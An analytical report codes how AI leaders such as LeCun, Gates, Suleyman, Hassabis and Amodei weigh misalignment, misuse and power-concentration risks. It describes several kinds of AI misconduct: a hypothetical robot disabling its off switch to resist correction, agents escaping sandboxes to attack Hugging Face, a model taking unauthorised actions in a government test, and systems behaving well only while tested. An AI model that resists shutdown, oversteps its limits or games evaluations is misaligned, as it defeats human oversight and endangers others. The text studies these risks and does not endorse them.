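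This works for harms that the designers foresee. But the robot could also lock the kitchen door or hide its off switch, and each such behavior needs its own penalty. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to write down, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they get it right.

LeCun answered that designers can add new terms when problems appear. He cited Facebook, which he said had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his own point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Facebook could fix the mistake because its software could not resist. A far more capable system might resist for the same reason that the coffee robot disables the person, since a changed objective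 would lead it to achieve less of its current one.

LeCun also argued that a robot loses its reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, that any machine is vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second AI built only to stop the first would win because specialised machines beat general ones. The first argument fits a single errand much better than an open-ended job such as running a power grid. The last requires people to align the second AI too.

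Bengio suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk to humanity's existence. In a world of 8 billion people, even the 0.1% chance of extinction implied by Bengio's figure amounts to an expected loss of 8 million lives.

LeCun has since acknowledged that choosing the right objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem". He told Thompson in 2025 that an AI system was about as likely to endanger at least some people as the listener's next jetliner was to blow up. Thompson pointed out that governments regulate aviation far more strictly than AI. LeCun replied that AI systems for medicine and driving also need official approval, and that chatbots don't because their risk of major harm is small. The comparison is also weak because the chance of disaster on one flight is much smaller than the chance of at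 least one disaster in a year of flights.

Critics doubt that LeCun's own design meets his standard. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that several drives he proposes building into the architecture work directly against human control. LeCun's paper also predicts that such agents will "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions", which is hard to reconcile with his assurance that machines won't inherit human drives.

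The Hugging Face attack hasn't changed LeCun's mind. In Forlini's interview, published on 1 October 2026, he said he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, blaming "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. A leak explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company. The boat that circled and caught fire to score points was also doing what its developers had rewarded. By the codebook's definition, an attack that the developers didn't intend is misalignment, even if a better sandbox would have prevented it.

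### Control by a few companies

On 29 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, the physicist Max Tegmark wrote on X that nobody could refute the arguments for existential risk "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied that the people doing "massive corporate lobbying" were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He accused the three of attempting regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to serve their companies' interests. Large companies can afford to comply with strict rules on AI research, while small firms and volunteers who publish their models often can't. If the "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, LeCun wrote, the result would be a catastrophe in which "a small number of companies will control AI". DailyAI reproduces the exchange.

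Three days later, LeCun wrote that regulating products was fine, and necessary for something like driving assistance, but that he opposed regulating research and development, especially through arbitrary limits on computation.

Hassabis denied the charge within days. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* quotes him as disagreeing with "most of those comments from Yann". He said governments should begin discussing superintelligent AI well before "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". Hinton offered himself as a counterexample to the theory that extinction fears were a big-tech conspiracy, since he had left Google to speak freely about them.

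Hinton's reply is a good answer to the claim that all such warnings are a sales tactic. It is a weaker answer to LeCun, who had accused three executives of lobbying and said that Hinton and Bengio were helping them "inadvertently". Neither reply settles whether the executives' proposals would have shut out competitors, because a sincere warning can still lead to rules that favour the person who gives it. LeCun's post didn't prove a motive either. By October 2026 he was calling Amodei "completely deluded", which suggests that Amodei believes his own warnings.

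The episode also shows why coders should work from original posts. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* lists Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as the third target instead of Amodei. But the article also quotes a line that helps coders set the level. After warning that a handful of American and Chinese companies could take over AI platforms and harm democracy and cultural diversity, LeCun wrote, "This is what keeps me up at night."

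He fears these companies mainly because of their influence over what people read and believe. In his 2025 conversation with Thompson, he predicted that AI assistants would supply people's "entire digital diet" and said that if the assistants all came from a few companies, this would be "the biggest danger", at least in the short term. He argues that no assistant is free of bias, so people need many of them for the same reason they need many newspapers. If everyone in Senegal got the news, legal advice and homework help from two assistants made in California, the two companies behind them could end up deciding which opinions sound reasonable there, even if nobody intended any harm.

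LeCun's remedy is open source, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. This suited Meta, which was publishing its Llama models, and in October 2023 he joked that at least one big technology company was "not lying about AI existential risk". His views may not have represented Meta's. He still feared control by a few companies after he left Meta, which is decent evidence that he wasn't just defending his employer.

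In 2026, after leaving Meta, he made the same case in a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He described Project Tapestry, which he had started with colleagues after failing to persuade Meta's leaders to take a major part in something similar. Each participating country or institution would train a shared model on its own computers, using its own data. The partners would exchange only the numbers that the model had learned, and combine them. A Senegalese university could therefore contribute its archives without handing them to anyone, and adapt the finished model for local use. Tapestry is meant to address the problem that downloading a company's model doesn't give anyone the ability to build the next one. But the project held its first workshop only in May 2026, and LeCun admitted that getting everyone to work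 together would be difficult.

Open release also lets criminals download the models. Hinton mocked the idea in 2023 by suggesting that people "open source nuclear weapons too".

### Misuse and his risk profile

LeCun says much less about misuse. In his UN speech, he described the argument that governments should restrict access to AI because people might use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and said "those dangers are very widely overstated". He compared restricting AI to restricting the printing press in the 15th century, and called it "medieval obscurantism".

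His record therefore includes a level for misuse. The level is 1 rather than 0 because he said the dangers were not "nearly as bad" as some people claim, which allows for some danger. This rating is based on one speech about open source, where he had good reason to play misuse down.

| Date | Role | Text | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Meta | Paris press event | 0 | Missing | Missing |
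| 29 October 2023 | Meta | Post on X | 0 | Missing | 3 |
| 8 July 2025 | Meta | Conversation with Thompson | 1 | Missing | 3 |
| February 2026 | AMI Labs | Reply to Bengio | 1 | Missing | Missing |
| 2026 | AMI Labs | UN keynote | Missing | 1 | 3 |
| 1 October 2026 | AMI Labs | Fortune interview | 0 | Missing | Paraphrase only |

The two 1s for misalignment are debatable. The first reflects the jetliner comparison, in which LeCun treats the danger as real but remote. The second reflects his remark that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe", which some coders might score as a 2, although he named no particular harm. The last row has no level for power concentration because the evidence is second-hand. El Destape's *Está delirando*, an Argentine news report on the interview, paraphrases him as worrying that large technology companies will influence the rules to protect themselves from new competitors.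 Journalists also chose what to report from the press event and the interview, so a missing score there may reflect what they left out.

LeCun fears control of AI by a small group of companies from the American West Coast and China. To prevent this, he proposes open models and rules that cover products but not research.

LeCun comes closest to giving a p(doom) in these texts with his jetliner comparison, where he called the probability of harm to at least some people "extremely, extremely small". His figure for human extinction would presumably be even lower. Including permanent dictatorship in the definition might not raise it much, because he warns of damage to democracy and culture but doesn't say it would last forever. He would score close to zero on a p(doom) scale, the same as someone who thinks AI threatens nobody.

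DailyAI calls LeCun an "AI risk skeptic". The label fits what he says about rogue AI and, more or less, biological weapons, but it leaves out his fear of control by a few companies. A government proposal to license only three companies to train large models, on the grounds that AI is too dangerous for anyone else, would be close to the catastrophe that he says keeps him awake. Someone who knew him only as a sceptic might expect him to find such a plan merely unnecessary.

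## Mustafa Suleyman, Demis Hassabis and Bill Gates: how far misuse comes first

LeCun thinks people overstate the danger of AI-made biological weapons, but several other technology leaders put it near the top of their lists. The evidence that they fear misuse more than loss of control is strongest for Bill Gates, who made the comparison himself in September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who now heads Microsoft AI, held roughly that view in 2023, but his later statements don't show that he still does. For Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, the evidence is mostly the order in which he lists his worries.

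### Gates ranks the two fears himself

Gates, who co-founded Microsoft, no longer holds an official position there but still informally advises its chief executive, according to The Daily Beast's *Bill Gates Shares Chilling AI Prediction*. On 27 September 2026, Kristen Welker of NBC's *Meet the Press* asked him whether AI was "powerful enough to end all of humanity". He said it was "certainly powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths", but that it was hard to "get to 100%".

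News outlets disagreed about what this meant. The Daily Beast took him to be saying that AI probably can't wipe out everyone, while the Italian news agency Adnkronos reported that he hadn't answered the question. The first reading is more plausible, since "100%" makes little sense unless he was talking about killing everybody. Israel National News' *Bill Gates warns AI could trigger events leading to 1 billion deaths* points out that Gates was describing how large a catastrophe could be, not predicting that one would happen. A coder can therefore use the billion deaths to rate the severity of the risk, but not its probability.

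"The thing that's urgent has to do with bad people using AI," Gates said, "not the AI going off on its own." Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026) reproduces the remark from Politico's report. Gates added that AI systems can't yet seize computers by themselves and resist being shut down.

Two days later he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that AI could already help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions of people. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also reports that he thinks small groups with AI could now design a pathogen worse than smallpox, a task that used to take the resources of a state.

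"Urgent" describes when a danger arrives, so Gates could consistently think that loss of control would be worse but come later. Osmonbekov writes that Gates thinks the imminent risk "outweighs" the long-term one, which goes slightly further than Gates's quoted words. Gates still merits a 3 for misuse because he spoke of a billion deaths and said AI makes nuclear weapons "look like nothing".

A kill switch is useful against a system that has started to act on its own, but much less useful against someone quietly using a chatbot to design a virus, because the company doesn't know there is anything to switch off. Gates therefore wants the law to require developers to monitor their models and keep records of what people do with them. He concedes that intent is hard to judge, since someone designing a drug and someone designing a weapon may ask similar questions.

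### What Gates said a month earlier

Gates sounded much more worried about control in August 2026, when he published a long essay on AI. He told GeekWire that he had expected lack of control to be "many years from now" but that "we're seeing lack of control" already. He described experts who admitted they might not be able to control their systems, and asked what kind of risk people had chosen to take. These statements deserve at least a 2 for misalignment.

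The August and September statements are compatible if "lack of control" covers systems that exceed their instructions and the September remark concerns only systems that nobody can switch off. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits the first description but not the second, because the agents broke into another company's computers but OpenAI could still pause its models. Gates's September remark therefore sets a demanding test for loss of control, and a coder who saw only that interview would give misalignment a 1.

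A coder who relied on headlines might miss the fear of misalignment that Gates expressed in August. The headline of Pringle (2026), *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, lists stunted child development, emboldened criminals and vanishing jobs, but not misalignment. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) summarises the same essay as a warning about jobs, cyber and biological risks, and systems that humans may struggle to control, which would count as misalignment.

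Fear of power concentration is harder to find in his record. His essay, reprinted as *Guest essay*, begins by saying that AI will be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". That injustice could simply mean that some people get rich while others lose their jobs, which falls under "other" in the codebook. GeekWire reports that the essay also warns of governments killing without a human making the decision. That is a serious fear about states, but it counts as a fear of power concentration only if the machines free a government from some check on its power, as they did for Helen's general.

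Gates worried about misuse well before 2026. In May 2023 he said he was "scared" of AI in the wrong hands, and he opposed a pause in research partly because of what "bad guys" could do (Bove, 2023, *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk’s call to pause new A.I. research*). That July he called the risks "real but manageable", and Fortune (2023) described him as dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity. He was less dismissive in his March 2023 essay, *The Age of AI Has Begun*, where he accepted that AI might run out of control but thought recent advances hadn't made the problem more urgent. A fair coding is 1. By January 2026 he was warning that a group outside government could use open-source AI to design a biological weapon (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*).

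### Suleyman and the two meanings of containment

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg in 2010, later started the chatbot company Inflection AI, and joined Microsoft in 2024. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he argues that AI and synthetic biology will spread so widely that governments may be unable to contain them, by which he means monitor, limit and, if necessary, shut them down.

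Early in the book, Suleyman describes a seminar where a speaker explained how cheap DNA synthesis was becoming and warned that one person could probably already kill a billion people. Others in the room dismissed the warning. The claim is the speaker's, but Suleyman clearly endorses it, because he uses the audience's reaction to illustrate how people avoid frightening conclusions. His misuse level is 3.

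Suleyman also scores a 3 for power concentration, based on the book. He thinks a government frightened by such attacks might put everyone under constant surveillance, and that AI would make this much easier. A country might therefore escape a catastrophe only by becoming a dictatorship. He describes a narrow path between the two outcomes, with technical safety research, audits and international agreements to keep societies on it.

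Suleyman's level for misalignment in 2023 is 2, because he thought the danger was serious but that focusing on it was a poor use of most people's attention. In the book, he complains that debates about superintelligence draw attention from nearer problems, and in September 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that the focus on existential risk had been a "completely bonkers distraction". That remark alone would point to a 0, but in the same interview he suggested that governments might require a licence for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own code, much as they do for handling anthrax. He also accepts in the book that a more intelligent entity could dominate humanity, as humans dominate other animals.

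By late 2025 Suleyman was giving much more of his attention to superintelligence. In November he announced a Microsoft team to build it, and in his essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* he wrote that nobody he had met could give a reassuring explanation of how to keep such a system safe. He proposed systems with limited autonomy that work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. In December he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us". In January 2026 he argued on X that developers must be able to contain a system before they try to align it, because they can't steer something they don't control.

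In 2023, Suleyman mostly used "containment" to mean keeping dangerous technology away from people who would misuse it, or at least limiting what they could do. In these later statements, he uses it to mean keeping an AI system within limits that people set. The actor he fears has changed from a person to a machine, and his level for misalignment has risen from 2 to 3. His profile changed less than the contrast between "bonkers distraction" and a promise to halt development suggests. He does not withdraw his earlier fear of engineered pandemics in the later statements.

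His job changed too. In 2023 he ran a company with a friendly chatbot, and by the end of 2025 he was recruiting for a laboratory whose stated aim was superintelligence. He uses the term "humanist superintelligence" to warn about rival designs, but it is also a brand. Still, his promise to stop could be very expensive for Microsoft if anyone held the company to it, which makes the fear behind it somewhat more believable.

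### Hassabis lists bad actors first

Hassabis often gives interviewers the same two worries. On CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2025, he first named people who repurpose AI for harmful ends, then the difficulty of controlling AI systems as they become more autonomous and powerful. That June, he gave CNN the same two worries in the same order. The BBC's report of his remarks at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 also put bad actors first and loss of control second.

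Hassabis may list misuse first because he fears it more, but the order could have other explanations. He may expect misuse sooner, think listeners will understand it more easily, or have settled on the order years ago and kept it.

Suppose a coder thinks that someone who fears misuse more would mention it first 90% of the time, and that someone who fears both risks equally but lists them in the order they expect them would do so 80% of the time. If the coder starts out thinking the two explanations are equally likely, one interview in which misuse comes first raises the probability that the speaker fears misuse more to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. More interviews with the same order would raise it further if they were independent, but a rehearsed answer repeated across interviews is closer to a single piece of evidence.

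Hassabis compared the two dangers directly on Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, which is much better evidence. When asked about them, he said they operate on different timescales and are equally important to address. The different timescales explain the order without any difference in priority. This also fits his remarks at an Axios event in December 2025, where he treated cyberattacks on energy and water systems as a danger that had almost arrived.

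Hassabis regularly presents both risks as his main worries, so on this evidence both get a 3. "Equally important to address" doesn't quite mean "equally grave", since someone might want equal effort on a small danger that is easy to fix and a large one that isn't. But a coder who ranked his fears by order of mention would be adding a preference that he explicitly declined to express.

He also declined to give Fridman a p(doom), because a number would imply more precision than anyone has. He said only that the probability was "non-zero" and probably not negligible.

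### Why a leader might put misuse first

Suleyman's book discusses Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. The cult had also tried to make biological weapons but lacked the skill. Because some people already want to commit mass murder, someone worried about misuse needs to show only that AI could supply the missing skill. Someone worried about rogue AI also has to explain why a system would want to escape control, and the usual explanation, instrumental convergence, is still disputed.

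Gates's argument rests more on timing, because he thinks AI can already help people kill on a mass scale, whereas uncontrollable systems are still to come. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted efforts to use its models for biological weapons research and cyber operations, and Israel National News reports that one user had sought help planning experiments with avian influenza. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also warned about biological risks. The disrupted efforts are good evidence that people tried to misuse the models, but they don't show that anyone could have finished a weapon.

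Misuse is also easier to test. Researchers can give two groups the same laboratory task, let only one group use an AI model, and measure how much better that group does. Testing for loss of control is harder because a capable system might recognise the test and behave well until it ends. A leader deciding whether to release a model next month may reasonably concentrate on the danger that researchers can measure by then.

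If such tests include only complete novices and experts, they will miss the people in between, such as a disaffected graduate student, who may gain most from AI. Novices might show little benefit because they can't handle a pipette, and experts might show little because they already know the answers. Even a good test helps only if companies agree on what to do with the result. Gates said he was "kind of shocked" that the criteria for reviewing models, and the actions to take afterwards, were missing, according to CNN's report in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development*.

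A less flattering reason to emphasize misuse is that it puts much of the blame on customers. If a terrorist abuses a chatbot, the company can call its product powerful and blame the terrorist, but if the chatbot escapes, the fault is in the product. Warning about misuse also supports the case for keeping a model's weights private, which lets Google and Microsoft charge for access.

Gates has less to gain than an executive, but his ties to Microsoft mean he isn't neutral. He told GeekWire that people in the industry who admit AI's dangers are told they are hurting its public relations while companies try to raise trillions of dollars. He also said that he knows basically every AI leader but Elon Musk, and that all the ones he knows are worried. If he is right, these leaders understate their fears in public, but his remarks don't show which fears they are hiding.

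### Why control might still come first

The main argument for prioritising loss of control over misuse is that its worst case could be worse. A pandemic cannot search for the people it misses, such as a submarine crew or the inhabitants of a remote island, which is one reason to agree with Gates that killing everyone would be difficult. An AI system trying to get people out of its way could look for survivors and adapt to their defences. If preventing extinction matters far more than preventing any disaster that leaves survivors, loss of control may deserve priority even if it is less likely.

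People could also learn from a first biological attack. They could develop vaccines, restrict the sale of DNA and hunt for the attackers, although these measures might come too late for millions of victims. But if an AI system took control, people might no longer be able to fix the mistake.

Work may also need to start first on the risk that arrives later, if preparing for it takes longer. Suppose attacks with engineered pathogens become feasible in two years, and a law to screen DNA orders takes one year to set up. Suppose AI systems capable of taking control arrive in ten years, but learning to control them takes fifteen. A government could wait a year to start on the law and still finish in time, but even if it started work on control today, it would finish five years late.

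The gap in timing may also be narrower than Gates suggested on NBC. Osmonbekov reports that OpenAI paused training in September 2026 for the second time in under three months while it investigated rogue behaviour. Anthropic temporarily halted the training of some unreleased models after one of its models took unauthorised actions in a British government cybersecurity test. These failures were much smaller than a takeover, but they meant that companies had to manage loss of control that month. They also weaken the argument that only misuse can be tested, since testers can record unauthorised actions.

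Which risk to address first depends on the decision being made. Someone choosing safeguards for next month's release has good reason to begin with misuse, while someone deciding which research to fund for the next decade has much better reason to begin with control. Hassabis's view that the two dangers have different timescales but equal importance is consistent with both choices.

### The three profiles and the extinction scale

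The levels below come from the statements above. Gates's 2026 scores are based on published extracts from his interviews, so editors may have cut remarks that would change the scores.

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 1 (March 2023); 2 (August 2026); 1 (September 2026) | 2 (May 2023); 3 (September 2026) | No clear statement |
| Suleyman | 2 (2023); 3 (November 2025 to January 2026) | 3 (2023) | 3 (2023) |
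| Hassabis | 3 (2025 and February 2026) | 3 (2025 and February 2026) | Missing from his usual list |

Gates's misalignment scores go up and down within a month, probably more because the questions differed than because he changed his mind. In August he was discussing whether companies were crossing their own safety lines. In September he was arguing that kill switches wouldn't stop a terrorist.

On a scale that measures only extinction risk, Gates would appear almost unconcerned. An attack that killed a billion people would kill about 12% of the world's population, more than the roughly 10% that Grey and Segerie set as the threshold for a catastrophe. But the survivors could recover, so even if Gates thought such an attack almost certain, it would not raise his estimate of the probability of extinction.

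Suppose, using invented figures, that Gates saw a 5% chance of an attack that kills a billion people and no chance of extinction. Another executive sees a 0.5% chance of extinction and expects no other disaster. In a world of 8.2 billion people, Gates's figures imply 50 million expected deaths and the other executive's imply 41 million. Yet Gates scores zero on the extinction scale and ranks below the other executive. Someone who cares greatly about future generations might defend that order, because extinction would also prevent future people from being born. But that is a judgement about which outcome matters more, and it is little guide to how worried Gates is.

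The same scale would exaggerate how much Suleyman's views changed. It would place him near the bottom in 2023 for his "bonkers distraction" remark and much higher by the end of 2025 for his promise to stop any system that might run away. That would make him look complacent in 2023, even though he had just published a book about engineered pandemics and permanent surveillance.

Hassabis would be difficult to rank because "non-zero" is consistent with both 0.1% and 30%. A researcher would have to leave him out or choose a number for him.

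## Dario Amodei: all three fears, in an order that depends on the text

Dario Amodei, who co-founded and runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has written at much greater length than Hassabis, who tends to give interviewers short answers. Amodei submitted written testimony to the US Senate in July 2023 and published three long essays on AI's risks and what to do about them in 2026. He expresses all three fears in these texts, but misuse comes first in two and misalignment in the other two, depending mostly on what he was trying to explain.

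### An order of arrival

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted risks by when he expected them. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, were already present or imminent. Medium-term risks would come in two or three years, when AI might be good enough at science to help people cause mass destruction, especially with biology. Long-term risks would come from systems that act on their own and resist control, and at the extreme could threaten humanity as a whole.

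Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks. Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether language models could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that are missing from Google and textbooks. The models of the time supplied some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that models two or three years later would supply them all. He called the long-term risks "at least potentially real", but thought they were so abstract and distant that lawmakers might do best to practise by addressing nearer ones.

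Amodei could honestly have told senators to start with biology while fearing an AI takeover more. He chose the medium term for its "alarming combination of imminence and severity", as Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) quotes him, and imminence can outweigh a large difference in severity. To use invented numbers, suppose a takeover would be ten times as bad as an engineered pandemic. The takeover has a 0.1% chance of happening in the next three years and a 10% chance over twenty, while the pandemic has a 5% chance in three years and a 20% chance over twenty. If the pandemic's harm counts as 1, the expected harm over three years is 0.05 for the pandemic and 0.01 for the takeover. Over twenty years, it is 0.2 for the pandemic and 1 for the takeover.

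Amodei used a similar order in June 2026, with cyberattacks first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that the most capable models pose real risks to banks and critical infrastructure. Biological risks "may soon follow", and serious autonomy risks, his term for AI systems acting against people's wishes, "may not be far behind".

In the same essay, Amodei suggests that the later risks are more severe, so a coder who treated the order of arrival as a ranking of severity would get it backwards. He explains in a footnote that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage and the catastrophe could be much worse. He also writes that AI-made biological weapons could threaten millions of people, while autonomous misbehaviour could in extreme cases threaten all of humanity.

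Amodei now puts cyberattacks ahead of biology because Mythos Preview made them an immediate problem, and he gives no sign that he thinks they are worse. His 2023 forecast about biological risks has held up reasonably well. Anthropic began blocking answers related to biological weapons in mid-2025, when its tests showed models approaching the point where they might pose a risk. But in June 2026, almost three years after the testimony, he described biological risks as still to come.

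### Five categories, three fears

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagined powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with 50 million inhabitants who are more capable than any Nobel laureate and work ten times as fast as everyone else. He listed five things a national security adviser should worry about, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei gave no probabilities for them and warned that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", so a coder has to work from his choice of words.

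Autonomy risks, which arise if the country has hostile goals of its own, count as misalignment at level 3. Amodei rejects the view that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, which he thinks relies on a vague argument with hidden assumptions. But models already behave in ways nobody intended, and some of that behaviour could become persistent and destructive. He calls the combination of intelligence, independence and poor controllability "both plausible and a recipe for existential danger". He also doubts that well-behaved systems would keep the others in check, since companies train their models in similar ways and the same fault could appear in many of them at once.

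In misuse for destruction, the country follows terrorists' orders. Amodei concedes that the people who might gain most from AI's help are often too disturbed to carry out a plan. But "added up across millions of people and a few years of time", he sees "a serious risk of a major attack" that might kill millions, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). For example, if 20 people a year tried to make a biological weapon and each had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three years would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. The level for misuse is also 3.

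Misuse for seizing power is the category most likely to mislead a coder, because Amodei calls it misuse but mostly describes power concentration. In his scenario, a dictator or a company controls the country of geniuses and uses it to dominate everyone else. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Helen's general hoped to escape that check. With autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, a government could entrench itself so deeply that its citizens might never remove it. Amodei writes, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," which merits a 3 for power concentration. The coder should add misuse only where he describes a deliberate abuse.

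The codebook mostly codes economic disruption as "other". Amodei predicts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he would bet "pretty strongly" against the labour market adjusting as it did to earlier technologies. But he argues that democracy depends on the economy needing most of the population, and that its social contract may fail if people lose that leverage, which the codebook counts as power concentration.

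Indirect effects are problems that might still arise if people dealt with all the other risks. Amodei's examples include destabilising advances in biology and a loss of human purpose. He expects such problems to come quickly but is much vaguer about how bad they would be. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that he proposes no defence against them. Indirect effects also fall under "other".

The podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) has a reading of the whole essay, and its chapter times roughly indicate how much attention the essay gives each fear.

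| Amodei's category | Code | Level | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy risks | Misalignment | 3 | 26 |
| Misuse for destruction | Misuse | 3 | 19 |
| Misuse for seizing power | Power concentration, sometimes with misuse | 3 | 19 |
| Economic disruption | Other, except 5.5 minutes on economic concentration of power | No single level | 23 |
| Indirect effects | Other | None | 4 |

Adding those 5.5 minutes to the time on seizing power gives misalignment 28% of the total, power concentration 27% and misuse 21%. A second coder might take Amodei's heading literally, mark everything about seizing power as both misuse and power concentration, and split the time equally between the two. Misuse would then rise from last place to first, at 31%, and power concentration would fall to 16%.

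### Whom he fears as a holder of power

Amodei's main worry in the January essay is the Chinese Communist Party. He writes that China is second only to the United States in AI and that its autocratic government already runs a high-tech surveillance state. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei then lists democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies and, fourth, AI companies. Amodei wants democracies to use AI for defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic opponents.

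He admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to call such companies "the next tier of risk". The phrase refers to their place in his list, below governments, and not to when the danger will arrive. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's CEO just warned everyone that the next big AI risk* mistakes this ranking for a timetable when it describes his remark as a warning about an "imminent threat", which is the opposite of the mistake that the June essay invites.

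Amodei has since repeated the point about companies. On a podcast in February, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had concentrated in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). In June he worried that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI, and cited the East India Company as a company that had taken on the powers of a state. His examples of checks on companies include regulation and Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. His warnings therefore implicitly include Anthropic, though he mentions it by name as part of the remedy. These statements support a 2 for AI companies and a 3 for governments.

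Amodei's focus on China has drawn criticism. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds it strange that he wants to help the American government develop weapons against a danger when he concedes that its most likely victims are the Chinese themselves. This objection leaves out his other fear, that a country ahead in AI would dominate others. Mowshowitz makes the better objection that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States.

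The objection also applies to Amodei's remedy. In June he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips and deny them to everyone outside. He also compared a country with powerful AI confronting one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. If he is right about the size of that advantage, the coalition would hold the kind of power he fears others having. His proposed safeguards would require members to reject AI-powered repression. Within the United States, he would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and might give judges an off switch for military ones. Anyone who shares his fear could fairly ask whether such rules would survive a government determined to break them.

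### What one summary leaves out

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei calls on AI companies to slow down so that safety work can keep pace with the models. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed the idea. Near the start of the essay, Amodei lists the risks as loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He leaves power concentration off this list, although two of the five sections in his essay from three months earlier dealt largely with it.

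If a coder used only that list and scored the omission as 0, Amodei would appear to have stopped fearing something that terrified him in January. But in the next paragraph he justifies building AI by saying that holding back might simply leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He similarly told the senators in 2023 that giving up the technology would hand its power to America's adversaries. He doesn't say in either remark what those governments would do with it. Since he gives this danger as a reason to build something he considers hazardous, a 2 seems fair for both texts.

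The purpose of the September essay explains the omission better than a change of mind does. Amodei called for a slowdown so that companies could spend the extra time making their models safe, which would do little by itself to restrain a government that controls an obedient system. Two developments had persuaded him. AI was contributing more and more to building its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Unlike LeCun, Amodei called the agents' behaviour misalignment. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Both developments concern control of AI systems, so it makes sense that control comes first.

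The choice of text also changes what he seems to want from governments. In 2023 he told the Senate that strict safety standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. In January 2026 he asked for limited rules, and in June he asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. In September he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling capable ones. Judged by the severity of his remedies, his fear would look lower in January 2026 than in 2023, even though he wrote in the January essay that the world was "considerably closer to real danger".

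### Critics who find him too mild or too self-serving

Mowshowitz is more worried than Amodei and thinks the January essay plays down the gravest risk. He objects to the phrase "autonomy risks" because it sounds much more civilised than "AI takeover" or "everyone dies". He also objects that Amodei dismisses more pessimistic people as quasi-religious. And he thinks Amodei wrongly imagines AI progress more or less stopping at the country of geniuses, because the geniuses would quickly build something more capable.

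Amodei and Mowshowitz also disagree about instrumental convergence. Amodei says that pessimists assume an AI system obsessed with one narrow goal, whereas real models are more psychologically complex. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, that the number of goals is irrelevant. A system that wants a hundred things has as much use for power as one that wants a single thing. This answers Amodei's objection well, but it doesn't show that a takeover is likely, because training might give a system principles that stop it from seizing power. Anthropic is trying to do this with a written constitution for Claude, which Mowshowitz admires but doesn't think is enough on its own.

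The complaint about wording is reasonable, but the one about substance is weaker, since Amodei asks whether AI could "militarily dominate the world" and writes of existential danger. Both men would get a 3 for misalignment. They mostly disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and a scale whose top score means "among the gravest" can't measure that.

In July 2023, two weeks before his testimony, Amodei said there was "maybe 10% or 20%" risk that AI "will go wrong", according to Fortune (2023). The figure isn't tied to any one risk, so it counts as "unspecified". *The Adolescence of Technology* gives no figure and says only that if people act decisively and carefully, "I would even say our odds are good".

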